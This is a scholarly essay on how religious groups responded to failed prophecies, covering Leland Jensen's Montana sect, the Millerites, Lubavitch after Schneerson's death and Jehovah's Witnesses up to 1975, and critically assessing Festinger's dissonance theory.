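Hardyck and Braden concluded that the five conditions were incomplete and proposed two more. The first was public ridicule, since the more outsiders mock a group, the more its members should need to justify themselves by winning people over. The second was how much support members already give one another. *When Prophecy Fails* had required only enough support to keep believers from giving up, but Hardyck and Braden thought a very close community might relieve the dissonance by itself, without converts. In Festinger's fraction, fellow believers would already add so much weight to the agreeing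 side that a few strangers could add little. Mrs. Shepard's church was such a community, with undisputed leaders and settled doctrine, and the press had treated it fairly.

Both suggestions are sensible, but they came after the result was known, and they make the theory harder to test. A group that falls apart can be explained by too little support among its members, and one that holds together without recruiting can be explained by too much. The theory then predicts recruiting only in groups with a level of support between the two, and nobody has said how to identify those groups in advance.

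### Montana, 29 April 1980

Leland Jensen was a chiropractor who had once been a well-known teacher of the Baha'i Faith, a religion that began in nineteenth-century Persia. The Baha'is expelled him in 1960 for backing Mason Remey, a rival claimant to the leadership. In 1969 a Montana court convicted him of molesting a fifteen-year-old patient and sentenced him to twenty years in prison. There he came to believe that he was the Joshua foretold in the book of Zechariah, and by 1971 he was predicting that a nuclear war over Middle Eastern oil would begin in 1980. He preached to twenty or thirty inmates twice a week. When he was paroled in 1973 he had a small group of converts, and with them he founded the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant (BUPC) in Missoula.

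In 1979 he predicted that the catastrophe would begin at 5:55 p.m. Mountain Daylight Time on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of mankind within an hour. He also wrote that a religion unable to name the day and the hour "lacks Divine Guidance".

About 150 people in Montana, Wyoming, Colorado and Arkansas planned to enter shelters. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near their leader, Jensen. Many ran up large bills for their shelters and had trouble paying them afterwards. Members also ran a civil-defence group called SAFE and kept Jensen's connection with it secret until the local paper exposed it. In the last weeks they worked in his print shop until two or three in the morning, trying to finish 10,000 copies of his latest book. The group drew jokes on the radio and a few crank calls, but people in Missoula were mostly indifferent.

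Balch's team joined about a month before the date, openly and with Jensen's permission, so this study avoids the worst problem of the Seekers study. The researchers collated pages, helped to prepare shelters and sat in three of them on the day. They interviewed 41 followers over the next six months. Barbara Mahnke later observed the sect for eight months in 1986, John Domitrovich took part from 1990 to 1995, and Vanessa Morrison observed it for almost a year in 1995 and 1996. Most of the 47 formal interviews with members must date from 1980, so the account of the later failures rests mainly on what the observers saw and overheard.

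In the community shelter, which served members who could not afford their own, almost nobody noticed 5:55 pass. Nobody had yet fixed the door securely, and people slipped out. Around 8:30 Balch went to a restaurant with a large group of believers, who ate mostly in silence and did not mention the bombs. At 12:15 a.m. the shelter manager finally asked a few people, casually, what they made of it. By then about two-thirds of the people who had been there that afternoon had left.

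An interviewer who arrived that week would have reported that the group was calm. Some members took several months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them. Others, who had struck the researchers as true believers before the date, now insisted that they had been skeptical all along. Balch suspected the same distortions in Hardyck and Braden's interviews. Here the observers could detect them because they had known the same people in April.

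Jensen moved the predicted date of the war to 7 May, at 6:11 a.m., and then to 22 or 23 May. He later admitted that by the end he had been "grasping at straws". The sect did not meet again until 16 May, when thirty-six believers came, compared with about eighty at the dinner on the eve of the predicted war. Jensen told them that the war would not come until they had recruited the 144,000 people mentioned in Revelation, and urged them to "Teach as you never have before!" He had brought a box of books for them to give away, but nobody took one. The classes for newcomers stopped. Hardly anyone taught the faith that summer, and by 27 September attendance at the regular feast had fallen to eleven.

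Attendance exaggerates the loss of faith, though. Some of the eighty had been friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen, and none of those came back. Others were exhausted, or had moved away to escape the quarrels and gossip that broke out within days of the failure. Balch and colleagues therefore counted as defectors only those who had believed Jensen was the promised Joshua and no longer did. Six months after the date, they found four in Missoula. Three of the four had been central figures in the sect, though one might expect most defectors to come from the fringe.

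The branches in other states fared much worse. Everyone in Arkansas gave up Jensen's teachings, as did most of the believers in Colorado and Wyoming. Only three in Colorado and possibly two in Wyoming, where he had once had about fifteen followers, were still loyal. Balch and colleagues wrote in 1997 that six months passed before anyone defected, but that could be true only of Missoula. They give no overall share of members who left, and computing one would be a mistake, because nobody knew how many believers there had been in April and everything the researchers knew about the other states came from eight interviews.

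That contrast seems to support Festinger's view that believers need company, but it has the same weakness as his comparison between Oak Park and East Lansing, because the groups differed in more than their distance from Jensen. The Colorado and Arkansas branches grew out of a tour he made in 1978, so their members had followed him for two years at most, while some in Missoula had followed him since his prison classes.

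Balch and colleagues also asked why the Montana believers were so demoralized when Mrs. Shepard's followers had emerged proclaiming victory. They attributed the difference to organization. An intercom had linked the True Word shelters, and each shelter had a strong leader who could deal with doubts as they arose. The members then faced the press together. A person who declares his faith in front of cameras and fellow believers commits himself to it again, whatever he privately thinks. Jensen's followers were scattered over four states, had CB radios but no plan for using them, and heard his explanations by word of mouth.

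This argument is plausible, but it rests on three cases, and the evidence for two of them is poor. We know about the True Word members' confidence only from what they said afterwards, and about the Seekers' only from a book whose credibility Kelly's archival work has badly damaged. Jensen also offered an explanation sooner than the argument implies. By 4 May he had printed four pages in red ink to go into his book, and his comparison of himself to Noah spread quickly. His followers had an explanation within a week, but it did not restore their enthusiasm.

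### Seven ways to explain a failure

By 1995 the sect's leaders had made twenty predictions. Jensen made two, one for 1980 and one tied to Halley's comet in 1986. Neal Chase, a convert from Wisconsin who took over much of the scriptural interpretation, made the other eighteen in the 1990s with Jensen's approval. The count evidently leaves out the fallback dates of May 1980. Balch and colleagues sorted the two leaders' explanations for the failures into seven types.

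1. The prediction came true spiritually. In 1991, when a meteor and massive earthquakes failed to arrive, Jensen said there had been a "spiritual earthquake", by which he meant the defection of one of his most important followers. This is Melton's spiritualization in its pure form.
2. It came true physically, but in an unexpected way. Reporters from as far away as Australia telephoned Jensen about the 1980 date, and he said that this coverage was the "bowl of wrath" that an angel in Revelation pours into the air.
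3. The leaders had miscalculated. Chase predicted that terrorists would destroy New York with a nuclear weapon in November 1992. After an ordinary bomb went off at the World Trade Center the following February, he found a verse in Daniel about lives being prolonged "for a season", took a season to be three months, and announced that he had been right to the second.
4. It was a prediction and not a prophecy. Prophecies come from God, Chase explained, whereas he and Jensen merely interpreted the Bible and could make mistakes like anyone else.
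5. They had a duty to warn. For the New York date Chase listed a passing comet, an approaching lunar eclipse and a gathering of rival Baha'is in the city. Had he kept quiet about such signs and the bomb gone off, the blood of the victims would have been on his hands.
6. God had granted a reprieve. In 1980 this gave the sect more time to recruit the 144,000.
7. The prediction was a test of faith. By the 1990s Jensen was calling 29 April 1980 "God's fire drill".

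These explanations are inconsistent. A prediction cannot both have come true spiritually and have been a miscalculation, nor can a war that God called off have been only a drill. Jensen and Chase used them side by side anyway, and Chase blamed human error on one occasion and claimed "a 100 percent track record" on another. The inconsistency may not have mattered much for their purpose, since a follower who found one explanation silly could accept another.

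In May 1980 a former naval officer telephoned Jensen to say that at the predicted moment the Soviet Union had launched a satellite carrying nuclear warheads. He said the Holy Spirit had told him this, although the local paper did report a launch that day. Most of the members the researchers interviewed were skeptical of the satellite and preferred the comparison with Noah. Many also quoted the verse in Matthew that no man knows the day or the hour. Jensen had scorned religions that could not name the hour, so these members were quietly dropping part of his teaching while staying loyal to him.

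### Leaders and followers

Jensen and Chase asserted their beliefs more strongly after each failure, but the other members of the sect mostly did not. The two men insisted in press releases that they had been right, and Balch and colleagues report that they sent some of these to the Vatican and the United Nations. They also gave interviews and went on radio talk shows, and they never seemed disheartened. The other members recruited less after the 1980 failure, and the failure of one date never made them more excited about a later one.

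The part of this finding about the leaders is less secure than it first appears. In their 1983 paper, Balch and colleagues describe Jensen's own efforts in 1980 as subdued. He issued one press release, wrote a letter that the local paper never printed, answered the reporters who called him, and otherwise did nothing to reach the outside world. He was forceful only in telling his followers to recruit. The evidence of a public campaign comes mostly from the 1990s, when it is hard to separate the effect of one failed prediction from the build-up to the next. Chase made eighteen predictions in six years, about one every four months, and issued strident press releases both before and after his dates.

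It is also unclear what the press releases reveal about belief. A leader who has named a date in public has more to lose than a follower who only accepted it, which is what Festinger meant by commitment. But a leader also has to explain the failure to keep his standing, and Jensen would have needed an explanation even if he had privately lost confidence. He later conceded that he was grasping at straws at about the time he was telling his followers to recruit 144,000 people. His behavior fits the prediction that recruiting will increase, but it is little evidence of whether he had become more certain.

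By 1982 members were recruiting and teaching the faith again, but Balch and colleagues noticed that the new converts were generally far more enthusiastic about it than those who had joined before April 1980. Much of the sect's recovery in zeal came from people who had never sat in a shelter waiting for the bombs. A visitor that year who had known the sect only at its low point might have credited the failed prophecy instead.

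Membership probably never passed 200 nationwide, though Jensen claimed to have thousands of followers around the world. A 1994 list shows 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere.

### Repeated failure

Jensen based his second prediction on his excuse for the failure of the first. He had said that the seven-year Tribulation described in Revelation began on 29 April 1980, which committed him to some catastrophe in 1987. He predicted that Halley's comet would cause it. The Earth's gravity would capture the comet on 29 April 1986, and the comet would break up and pelt the planet with debris for a year. The rest of it would then fall and raise tidal waves thousands of feet high.

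For a while the old excitement returned. Members talked mostly about the comet at almost every meeting, and in March 1986 the sect announced the prediction to the press. But members made hardly any preparations. They had dismantled their shelters, including Jensen's, and he now taught that Missoula was safe because it was remote and mountainous and because the Promised One lived there. If they did need shelter, he thought they could stock the tunnels under the university and the city center in three days.

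They also began to excuse the failure before it happened. Balch and colleagues call these excuses disclaimers, sociologists' term for remarks meant to head off embarrassment in advance. The sect's self-taught comet expert suggested that God might be using the comet to distract attention from asteroids, the real danger. Some members thought it might be another test of their faith, and others said that Jensen was "only a man". On the evening of 28 April the members held a potluck dinner at which no one mentioned the comet. The next morning they went to work or school as usual, and the researchers saw none of the confusion of 1980. Virtually everyone ignored the 1987 date, and Jensen himself began to ridicule the Tribulation as an idea of "the Christian sects".

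Most of these disclaimers were the excuses of 1980, such as "it was only a test", now made before the predicted date instead of after it. Saying in advance that "it may be only a test" lets a believer go along with a prediction without quite expecting it to come true. This matters a great deal for the theory, because dissonance requires a conviction for the event to contradict, and someone who has already allowed that the comet may be a distraction has little conviction that it will strike.

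Members in the 1990s also had less to justify to themselves when a prediction failed, because hardly anyone had taken a step as large as going into debt for a concrete shelter. Twice, when Chase expected earthquakes, members packed their belongings and camped in parks or their back yards. A few newer members stored survival gear. Those who had been through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take the new dates seriously. Some members no longer bothered to explain a failure, and one remarked that a number of earlier predictions had not come true either.

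Jensen had forecast worldwide catastrophes in the 1980s, but Chase predicted local disasters that would lead to Armageddon in stages, so no single failure counted for much. In 1993 both leaders began using disclaimers, as their members already had. One of that year's dates for the destruction of New York was 4 September, the anniversary of the death of Jensen's wife. Before the day was over, Jensen was wondering whether the true date might be the 8th, the anniversary of her burial. Ahead of the next date, Chase said he did not really care whether the bombing came "today, tomorrow, or next year".

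By this time the sect no longer met the conditions for a test of Festinger's theory. Balch and colleagues say that deep conviction had become confined to Jensen and a few people close to him, and members had little at stake. Unlike the summer of 1980, then, the calm of the 1990s is not evidence against the theory. It does show a gap in the theory, since Festinger and his colleagues described a single shock and said little about people who learn to expect one.

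The sect kept recruiting throughout the 1990s, but few members mentioned the dates when teaching newcomers. One of Jensen's staunchest supporters advised prospective members "not to lay any stock in the predictions". Even the bomb at the World Trade Center, the closest any prediction had come to being right in fifteen years, did not revive interest. A former vice president of the sect's governing council said that people had become immune to the dates and would mostly be shocked if one came true.

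That council took up much of the energy that had once gone into shelters. Jensen set it up in 1991 with twelve members to prepare for the body he expected to govern the world after the apocalypse. It followed Robert's Rules of Order, passed "laws" on members' conduct, and spent long meetings on administrative detail and other people's marriages and gambling. Balch and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which an organization replaces its original aim with one it can achieve.

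Members left at a faster rate in the 1990s. They said they resented the council's intrusions and disagreed over doctrine, especially over who should succeed to the office of Guardian, which Remey had claimed. Balch and colleagues think the failed prophecies had little to do with these departures. But former council members suggested that the sect had created its new offices and activities partly to keep people motivated as the predictions lost influence. If so, the failures contributed indirectly, by helping to produce the institution that was driving members away.

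## Schism after failure: the Millerites and Lubavitch

Jensen's followers in Montana accepted different excuses for the same failure and kept meeting together. In a larger movement, people who explain a failure differently may form factions that may later become separate churches, as happened to the Millerites in the United States after 1844. The Lubavitch Hasidim, a Jewish movement, also split into factions after the 1994 death of the leader many members believed was the messiah, but the factions still share schools, streets and a headquarters.

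### Miller's dates

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in upstate New York, based his prediction on a verse in the book of Daniel that says the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Like many Protestants of his time, he read each day as a year, and he took the cleansing to mean the return of Christ. He started counting in 457 BC, the usual date for a Persian king's decree about Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave him 1843, by which he meant a Jewish year running from March 1843 to March 1844.

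After that year passed without the predicted event, another preacher, Samuel Snow, found a mistake in the calculation. There was no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 years from 457 BC end in 1844. Snow added that the Jews had cleansed their sanctuary on the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh month, which by his calendar fell on 22 October. The new date spread through the movement's camp meetings from August, and some farmers left their crops in the fields.

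Festinger and his colleagues used this excitement as evidence that disappointed believers become more fervent. But it came months after the first failure, along with a new and more exact date. As with Neal Chase's predictions in Montana, the effect of the last failure is hard to separate from the effect of anticipating the next date.

Nobody knows how many people were waiting. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, estimates 50,000, which probably goes back to a guess Miller made in 1845. Later historians have often allowed for up to twice as many, plus a far larger number who were curious or nervous. The Millerites kept no common membership roll, and most had belonged to Methodist, Baptist or other churches before they heard of Miller. So there is no firm starting figure for calculating how many left.

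### After 22 October 1844

The day became known as the Great Disappointment. Many Millerites left the movement and either returned to their old churches or joined none. They are the hardest to trace, because people who quietly leave a movement seldom write memoirs about it. Some could not easily go back, because their churches had expelled them or they had left denouncing those churches as Babylon.

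A second group admitted that the date was wrong but still hoped for Christ's return. Melton quotes Miller's statement, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment", and calls this an extreme minority position, which seems to be a misreading. Miller apparently wrote those words in May 1844, after the first failure, and added that he still believed the day was near. In November he wrote that he had fixed his mind on another time, which was today, and each day after that, until Christ came. The largest organized party of Millerites settled on roughly the view that the date was wrong but the hope still stood.

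A third group kept Snow's date but reinterpreted what had happened on it. Hiram Edson and other believers had waited in his barn in Port Gibson, New York, until midnight. At dawn some of them went home. According to Melton, Edson led the rest in prayer until they had convinced one another that God would show them their mistake, and then they set out to comfort other believers nearby. On the way, Edson thought of a passage in Hebrews that describes Christ as a high priest in a heavenly temple. Miller's followers had expected Christ to come out of that temple on 22 October. Edson concluded that Christ had instead entered its inner room for the first time that day, because he had work to do there before coming to earth.

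Melton takes the episode as a model of how groups recover. In his view, they first repair their ties with one another, then find an explanation, and don't try to convert strangers. But he got the story through a historian of Edson's own church, and Edson seems to have written his account many years later, when his explanation was already church doctrine. The timing of the answer, the very next morning, is also a little too convenient. Edson may have the order of events in the barn right, but his account is poor evidence of what the people who went home at dawn were thinking.

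Some Millerites said that Christ had returned spiritually, in the hearts of believers, and some of these joined the Shakers, who already taught something similar. Others picked new dates. Melton notes that each failed date left fewer people willing to accept the next one.

### Albany and the Adventist churches

By the winter of 1844–45 the parties were quarrelling over how to respond to the failure. Part of the quarrel concerned the "shut door", a phrase from Jesus's parable of the bridesmaids. Some believers held that on 22 October God had closed the door of salvation to everyone who had rejected Miller's warning. These believers had no reason to preach to the public. Joshua Himes, the Boston minister who had organized Miller's publicity, wanted to go on preaching.

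Himes, Miller and their allies met at Albany on 29 April 1845. They agreed that Christ would return soon and in person, set no date, and refused to cooperate with people who were making new practices a test of faith. Their own side soon split. One wing became the Evangelical Adventists, who organized in 1858 and died out early in the twentieth century. Another, which had gathered around a new date in 1854, formed the Advent Christian Church in 1860 and now has some tens of thousands of members. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether the dead are conscious, a question unrelated to the failed prediction of 1844.

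The third group grew from Edson's circle and others who thought something had happened in heaven. Ellen White, a young woman from Maine whose followers took her visions as divine guidance, led it with her husband James and a retired sea captain, Joseph Bates. They adopted Saturday as the Sabbath. At first they also believed in the shut door, so for several years they argued with other Adventists and made little effort to convert the public. The group that defended the date most completely therefore recruited the least, the reverse of what Festinger and his colleagues predicted. It turned to wider missions only after it gave up the shut-door belief in the early 1850s. It organized as the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863 with about 3,500 members and now has more than 22 million.

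These figures help explain a disagreement about whether the Millerites survived. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that "by spring of 1845" the movement had "virtually disappeared". Melton replied that several million Millerites are living today. Festinger meant the campaign that had united people from many churches behind one date, while Melton meant the churches that trace their descent from it. The campaign was over by the time of the Albany Conference, although the movement had not quite vanished, since it could still call a conference.

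Neither description shows how many individuals kept their faith. If there were 50,000 Millerites in 1844, the Seventh-day Adventists of 1863 equalled only 7 per cent of them, and some of those Adventists must have joined since. This is inconsistent with Melton's statement that "most Millerites" gradually embraced Edson's explanation. The 22 million are almost entirely later converts and their descendants, so they are evidence of successful missions, not of how people coped with 22 October. Dawson, citing Melton, lists the Millerites as having survived only "for a time", though Melton had pointed to their survival into the present. Both verdicts are defensible, depending on whether one means the original campaign or the churches that grew out of it.

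### The hope that the Rebbe was the messiah

Chabad, also called Lubavitch, is a branch of Hasidism, a movement of Jewish piety that began in eighteenth-century Eastern Europe. Each branch follows a rebbe, a spiritual leader whom members consult about marriage, work and where to live. Menachem Mendel Schneerson became the seventh Lubavitcher rebbe in 1951. From Brooklyn, he sent married couples around the world as emissaries to bring lapsed Jews back to religious practice. He taught that this work would hasten the coming of the messiah.

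In *The work of the present*, Kravel-Tovi and Bilu describe how the Rebbe's success came to be seen as proof that he was the messiah. The Rebbe said that the preparations were complete and that even the buttons on the messiah's garments had been polished. His followers took the collapse of the Soviet Union and the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War as confirmation. A tradition that the messiah would follow a line of seven leaders also pointed to him, as did the fact that he had no children and named no successor.

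The Lubavitcher Rebbe never openly claimed to be the messiah. According to Rabbi Adin Steinsaltz, whose account Tablet summarizes, the Rebbe cut short a song that named him as the messiah and said that he really ought to leave the room. Many Hasidim believed it anyway, and Steinsaltz thinks that after the Rebbe's stroke in 1992 most considered it an urgent possibility. The Rebbe also never set a date for the redemption. He taught that it might come at any moment, so the passing of a particular day could not prove him wrong. But many of his followers were sure that he would not die before completing his mission, and his death could prove them wrong.

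Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, died on 12 June 1994. The authorities had prepared for hysteria with a plan called Operation Demise, which put police, social workers and psychiatrists on call for Crown Heights, the Brooklyn neighbourhood where he lived. About 12,000 mourners crowded the street. Across from the building where his body lay, a small group danced and drank vodka because they believed he was about to rise. Their celebration unnerved most of the other mourners.

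The sociologist William Shaffir, who reports these scenes in *When Prophecy Is Not Validated* (1995), had been studying the movement before the Rebbe died. Afterward he gathered about fifty interviews, mostly in Canada and Israel, and made short visits to the Brooklyn headquarters. At first people told him of their shock. "I'm a broken man and Lubavitch is broken", one man said. Within weeks, though, they were offering explanations. Some said they had been right about who the messiah was and wrong about the timing. Others said that the Rebbe had passed the work on to them, or that their generation had not deserved redemption ("We blew it"). Still others said that a righteous man is more present in the world after his death than before it, so the Rebbe could now watch over each of them all day.

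One of Shaffir's interviews comes close to a before-and-after comparison. Shaffir had known a follower who was certain that the Rebbe would not die. When Shaffir asked him how he squared this with the burial, the man replied that the Talmud and the Zohar, a work of Jewish mysticism, speak of a messiah who dies and revives. The man had given up the prediction but kept the conclusion it was meant to support, that the Rebbe was the messiah. Shaffir learned that some members had known of these texts while the Rebbe was alive but that nobody had dared to publicize them, so the movement did not have to invent an explanation in June 1994.

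Shaffir concludes that the overwhelming majority of Lubavitchers kept their commitment and continued to recruit. He found no exodus from Crown Heights, and one follower told him that nobody he knew had lost his faith or shaved off his beard. This was probably true of most members, but the interviews are weak evidence for an overwhelming majority because Shaffir spoke to Lubavitchers, including officials, and not to people who had left. A movement newspaper listed 93 institutions set up since the Rebbe's death, but the list appeared in December 1994, within six months of the funeral, so many of them were presumably planned before he died.

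Simon Dein, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, observed the Lubavitchers of Stamford Hill in London for eight years. In *Lubavitch* (1997), he wrote that dissonance had led to "enhanced commitment" to messianic belief and activity, which leaves open which of the two rose. *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails* (2001) is more critical of Festinger's theory and notes that others had challenged it on empirical and theoretical grounds.

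His third report, Dein's *Mosiach is here now* (2002), describes a change over time. When the Rebbe died, the Stamford Hill Hasidim said that he was more powerful without the hindrance of a body, much as Melton's account of spiritualization would lead one to expect. Later some claimed that he had never died, and several said that he was God. The most extreme denial therefore spread after the first shock had passed, at least in London. (In Israel, a few people refused to believe in the death from the first day.)

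### Two parties in one movement

Before 1994 the Lubavitchers disagreed mainly about tactics, especially whether to tell the world that the Rebbe was the messiah. Afterwards they also disagreed about whether he was dead. The messianists, or *meshichistim*, proclaim him the messiah. Kravel-Tovi and Bilu report that most of them deny that he died and call the funeral an illusion to test their faith, while the more moderate pray at his tomb for his resurrection. Their opponents accept the death and say he still has spiritual influence. Nobody has reliable numbers for either party, and many Lubavitchers don't fit neatly into either.

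Kravel-Tovi spent three months in the autumns of 1999 and 2000 at 770 Eastern Parkway, the building that houses Lubavitch's headquarters, main synagogue and the Rebbe's old office. Three times a day, a student unrolled a carpet and uncovered the Rebbe's armchair, and the congregation opened a path from the stairs for the Rebbe. After prayers they sang him out again. People who wanted his advice slipped a letter at random into a volume of his collected correspondence and read the answer there.

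Most of the autumn pilgrims in those years were Israeli teenagers, and the majority had never met the Rebbe. Their enthusiasm shows how well the messianists could pass on their belief, but it is little evidence of what happened to people whose expectations failed in 1994. Young people could also lose interest. In JTA's *Twenty years after rebbe’s death, has Chabad changed?* (2014), a nineteen-year-old in Brooklyn said that her generation had no clear guidance and was "just floating". Her teachers grew angry when pupils chattered through videos of the Rebbe's talks.

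Journalists and scholars had expected the movement to split or shrink. There was a precedent in Sabbatai Zevi, some of whose followers abandoned Judaism after he converted to Islam. Chabad instead grew from about 1,200 emissaries in 1994 to more than 4,100 in 2014, according to JTA. Moment's *From the Margins to the Mainstream* (2024) gives about 3,500 in 2000 and about 5,000 in 2024, and Israel National News, in *Thousands of Chabad emissaries from 111 countries gather*, reports 6,489 families in 2026.

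These figures come largely from the movement and are uneven. They imply nearly 400 new emissaries a year up to 2000 and about 40 a year from 2000 to 2014, although Moment reports that two new couples go out every week, or about 100 couples a year. Some of the counts must have used different definitions. Chabad has clearly grown, however. The demographer Ira Sheskin counted 346 Chabad synagogues in the United States in 2001 and 1,036 in 2020, while other Orthodox, Conservative and Reform synagogues declined.

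A sociologist writing for JTA began his explanation of Chabad's survival with Festinger's theory that people whose belief has failed try harder to convince others of it. The growth in the number of emissaries is doubtful evidence for this theory. Chabad was already expanding while the Rebbe was alive, and nobody has compared the growth rates before and after 1994. The growth also has ordinary causes, since emissaries' children become emissaries and wealthy donors help start new centres. Most importantly, emissaries ask lapsed Jews to light candles and come to dinner, not to adopt the belief that failed. A campus emissary told Moment that turning people into Hasidim had never been the aim, and 76 per cent of American Jews who often or sometimes take part in Chabad activities do not call themselves Orthodox.

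### Why the dispute stayed inside one organization

The absence of an heir helped keep Lubavitch together. Hasidic movements have often divided when followers chose between rival successors, but neither Lubavitch party has put forward an eighth rebbe. Shaffir expected that the movement would eventually have to appoint one and that this might split it. More than thirty years later it has not appointed one, and *The Chabad Paradox*, in the Jewish Review of Books, describes a successor as inconceivable even to moderates. Committees took over the administration, and both parties could still claim the same leader.

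The central organizations and the messianists also both had something to lose from an open split. Merkos, the body that oversees the emissaries, must approve new centres and has restrained messianism among the emissaries. A rabbi who broke away would risk his standing in the network. The leadership repudiates the messianists less firmly than some critics would like. In 1996 the Rabbinical Council of America, which represents many Orthodox rabbis, resolved that Judaism has no place for a messiah who dies and is resurrected before finishing his mission. My Jewish Learning's *Chabad Messianism* reports that David Berger, a leading critic, hoped to isolate the messianists. If the leadership had taken the same position, it would have had to expel some of its own members' relatives, teachers and donors.

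Money is a less convincing explanation. New centres receive no funding from headquarters and raise most of their money locally, so a determined messianist could probably finance a breakaway congregation. Moment mentions unsanctioned outposts, called "mushrooms" in Chabad slang, which suggests that some people have done something similar without founding a rival movement.

Probably more important, the two beliefs about the Rebbe usually require the same conduct. Followers keep the same laws, study the same talks and do the same outreach whether they think he is alive or dead. The Millerites' explanations required different conduct. A believer in the shut door could not join Himes in a missionary campaign, and a congregation that rests on Saturday cannot easily share a calendar with one that rests on Sunday.

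The exception in Lubavitch is the synagogue at 770, where the two sides have to agree on what to do in a single room and have fought, sometimes physically. When the central bodies put up a plaque that called the Rebbe "of blessed memory", a phrase for the dead, vandals attacked it. World Jewish Congress (2006) reported that a New York court upheld the owners' right to the plaque and expressly took no side on whether he was the messiah. The following year Harkavy (2007), a judge of the same court, ruled on the owners' claim to eject the congregation that ran the synagogue, and JTA called the decision a victory for the non-messianists. The dispute continued, and according to Moment's *Court Issues New Ruling Over Chabad World Headquarters*, a court ruled in January 2024 that the central bodies owned the buildings but could not evict the synagogue's caretakers. By then the two sides had been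 in litigation for twenty years and were still praying in the same building.

### What each party kept

| Party | What it kept | What it gave up | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albany Adventists | Christ's visible return, soon | The date of 22 October 1844 | Himes and Miller |
| Sabbath-keeping Adventists | The date | The visible event expected on it | Ellen and James White, Bates |
| Lubavitch messianists | The Rebbe as messiah | The expectation that he would visibly complete his mission in 1994 | Activists and rabbis, with a base at 770 |
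| Lubavitch non-messianists | His teachings, mission and spiritual presence | Public claims that he is the messiah | The central organizations |

Each party gave up a claim that outsiders could check and kept one that they could not. The safest position was to expect the event without setting a date. The followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, learned this after she died in 1814 without bearing the holy child she had promised. One successor set a date for the child's return and lost his credibility to another who set none. The Albany Adventists stopped setting dates after two failures, and the Rebbe had taught his followers from the start to expect the event without one.

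A choice of explanations keeps disappointed believers in a movement, because each can find one he is able to accept. A single explanation would have lost people. Edson's heavenly sanctuary would hardly have satisfied Himes, and a Lubavitch leadership that required everyone to say that the Rebbe was dead and not the messiah would have driven out the congregation at 770. Schism provides a choice of explanations, but a movement can also offer one without dividing. The Hasidim Shaffir studied held half a dozen explanations among them in the first months and stayed together, as Jensen's much smaller sect did.

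Some Millerites who could have lived with an unexplained failure must have left because of the quarrels that came with separation, though nobody counted them. Separation also freed the Sabbath-keeping Adventists to develop practices that the Albany party would never have accepted, and a church organized around those practices later spread across the world. That freedom helped the movement's later growth far more than it helped to keep the people who had waited in October 1844.

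## Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

A great many Jehovah's Witnesses expected Armageddon and the end of the present world in 1975. They kept far better records than the Millerites. Nobody counted the Millerites, so historians can only guess how many gave up after 1844. In the 1970s Witnesses reported their preaching hours each month, and the Watch Tower Society, the corporation that directs the movement, printed the world totals every year, both before and after 1975.

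### The earlier dates

Charles Taze Russell founded the movement in Pennsylvania in the 1870s and took much of his chronology from Nelson Barbour, a former Millerite. Many of Russell's dates were for past events, such as the pope's imprisonment in 1799, which he thought was part of God's timetable. Chryssides, a scholar of new religions, concludes that the Witnesses have mostly been interpreting history rather than predicting it, and that a study of a flying-saucer group cannot help explain them. That is true of 1799, but he grants that the Witnesses also had hopes for 1914, 1925 and 1975 that failed.

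Russell reached 1914 by counting 2,520 years from the Babylonian conquest of Jerusalem, which he put in 606 BC. His followers hoped to rise to heaven that year. They did not, but a world war broke out, which made the date easier to keep than the Millerites' 22 October 1844. The Witnesses now teach that Christ began to rule invisibly in heaven in 1914. Because there is no year zero, 2,520 years from 606 BC end in 1915. The Millerites had made the same mistake and moved their end date by a year, but the Watch Tower Society kept 1914 and moved the conquest of Jerusalem to 607 BC.

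*The Finished Mystery*, a Watch Tower book published in 1917, predicted that the saints would be glorified in the spring of 1918 (quoted in Feuerbacher, *Statements Concerning 1918, 1925 and 1975*). Joseph Rutherford, who had taken over after Russell's death, then expected Abraham and the other patriarchs to rise from the dead in 1925. He set no new date when they failed to appear, but in 1929 his followers built a house in San Diego for the patriarchs.

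The numbers after 1925 are contradictory. Attendance at the Memorial, the yearly commemoration of Christ's death, fell from 90,434 in 1925 to 17,380 in 1928. But the Watch Tower Society's 1979 yearbook gives an average of 23,988 active preachers for 1928, up from 3,868 in 1918. The 1928 attendance figure can hardly be complete, since fewer people would have attended the most important service of the year than preached in an average month. The year 1918 is also a poor baseline, because eight leaders went to prison that year and preaching almost stopped. Many people probably left after 1925, but these figures cannot show what share.

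Starting in 1917, several groups also broke away from the movement. The failed dates were among their grievances, but they objected mainly to Rutherford's control and his changes to Russell's teaching.

In his 1970 history of the movement, Zygmunt found much the same sequence after each failure. Members were puzzled and disappointed, and they preached less while they waited. Later their leaders announced that the prophecy had come true in part, through an event in heaven that nobody could check, and pointed to events on earth as signs of it. They moved the rest of the prophecy into the future, and preaching revived. Kelly fairly cites this history against Festinger because recruiting fell after the failures, but whether it appears to fall or recover depends on how long after a failure one looks.

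### How 1975 became a date

The 1975 date came from a dispute over one Hebrew letter. According to the first book of Kings, Solomon began building his temple 480 years after the exodus from Egypt. Russell believed that a copyist had confused two similar letters and that the number should be 580, which agreed better with a passage in Acts. In 1935 a Watch Tower magazine rejected this correction, and the society later shortened its chronology by about a century, moving the creation of Adam from 4129 BC to 4026 BC.

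Russell had taught that the first 6,000 years of human history ended in 1873. Under the new chronology, they would end in the autumn of 1975. The Witnesses expected Christ to reign for a thousand years, and it seemed fitting that his reign should be the seventh thousand, as the sabbath follows six days of work. As Chryssides points out, the 1975 date came from applying Russell's old method to a corrected chronology, not from a need to replace a date that had failed.

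In the summer of 1966 the society released *Life Everlasting in Freedom of the Sons of God*, a book by its vice-president, Frederick Franz, with a table showing the 6,000 years ending in 1975. In a talk reprinted in the blog post *The Euphoria of 1975* (2012), Franz asked whether Armageddon would be over and Satan bound by then. He answered, "It could!" and then added, "But we are not saying." In 1968 an article in *The Watchtower*, "Why Are You Looking Forward to 1975?", said that Christ's reign might not begin exactly when the 6,000 years ended, but suggested that the difference might be only "weeks or months, not years".

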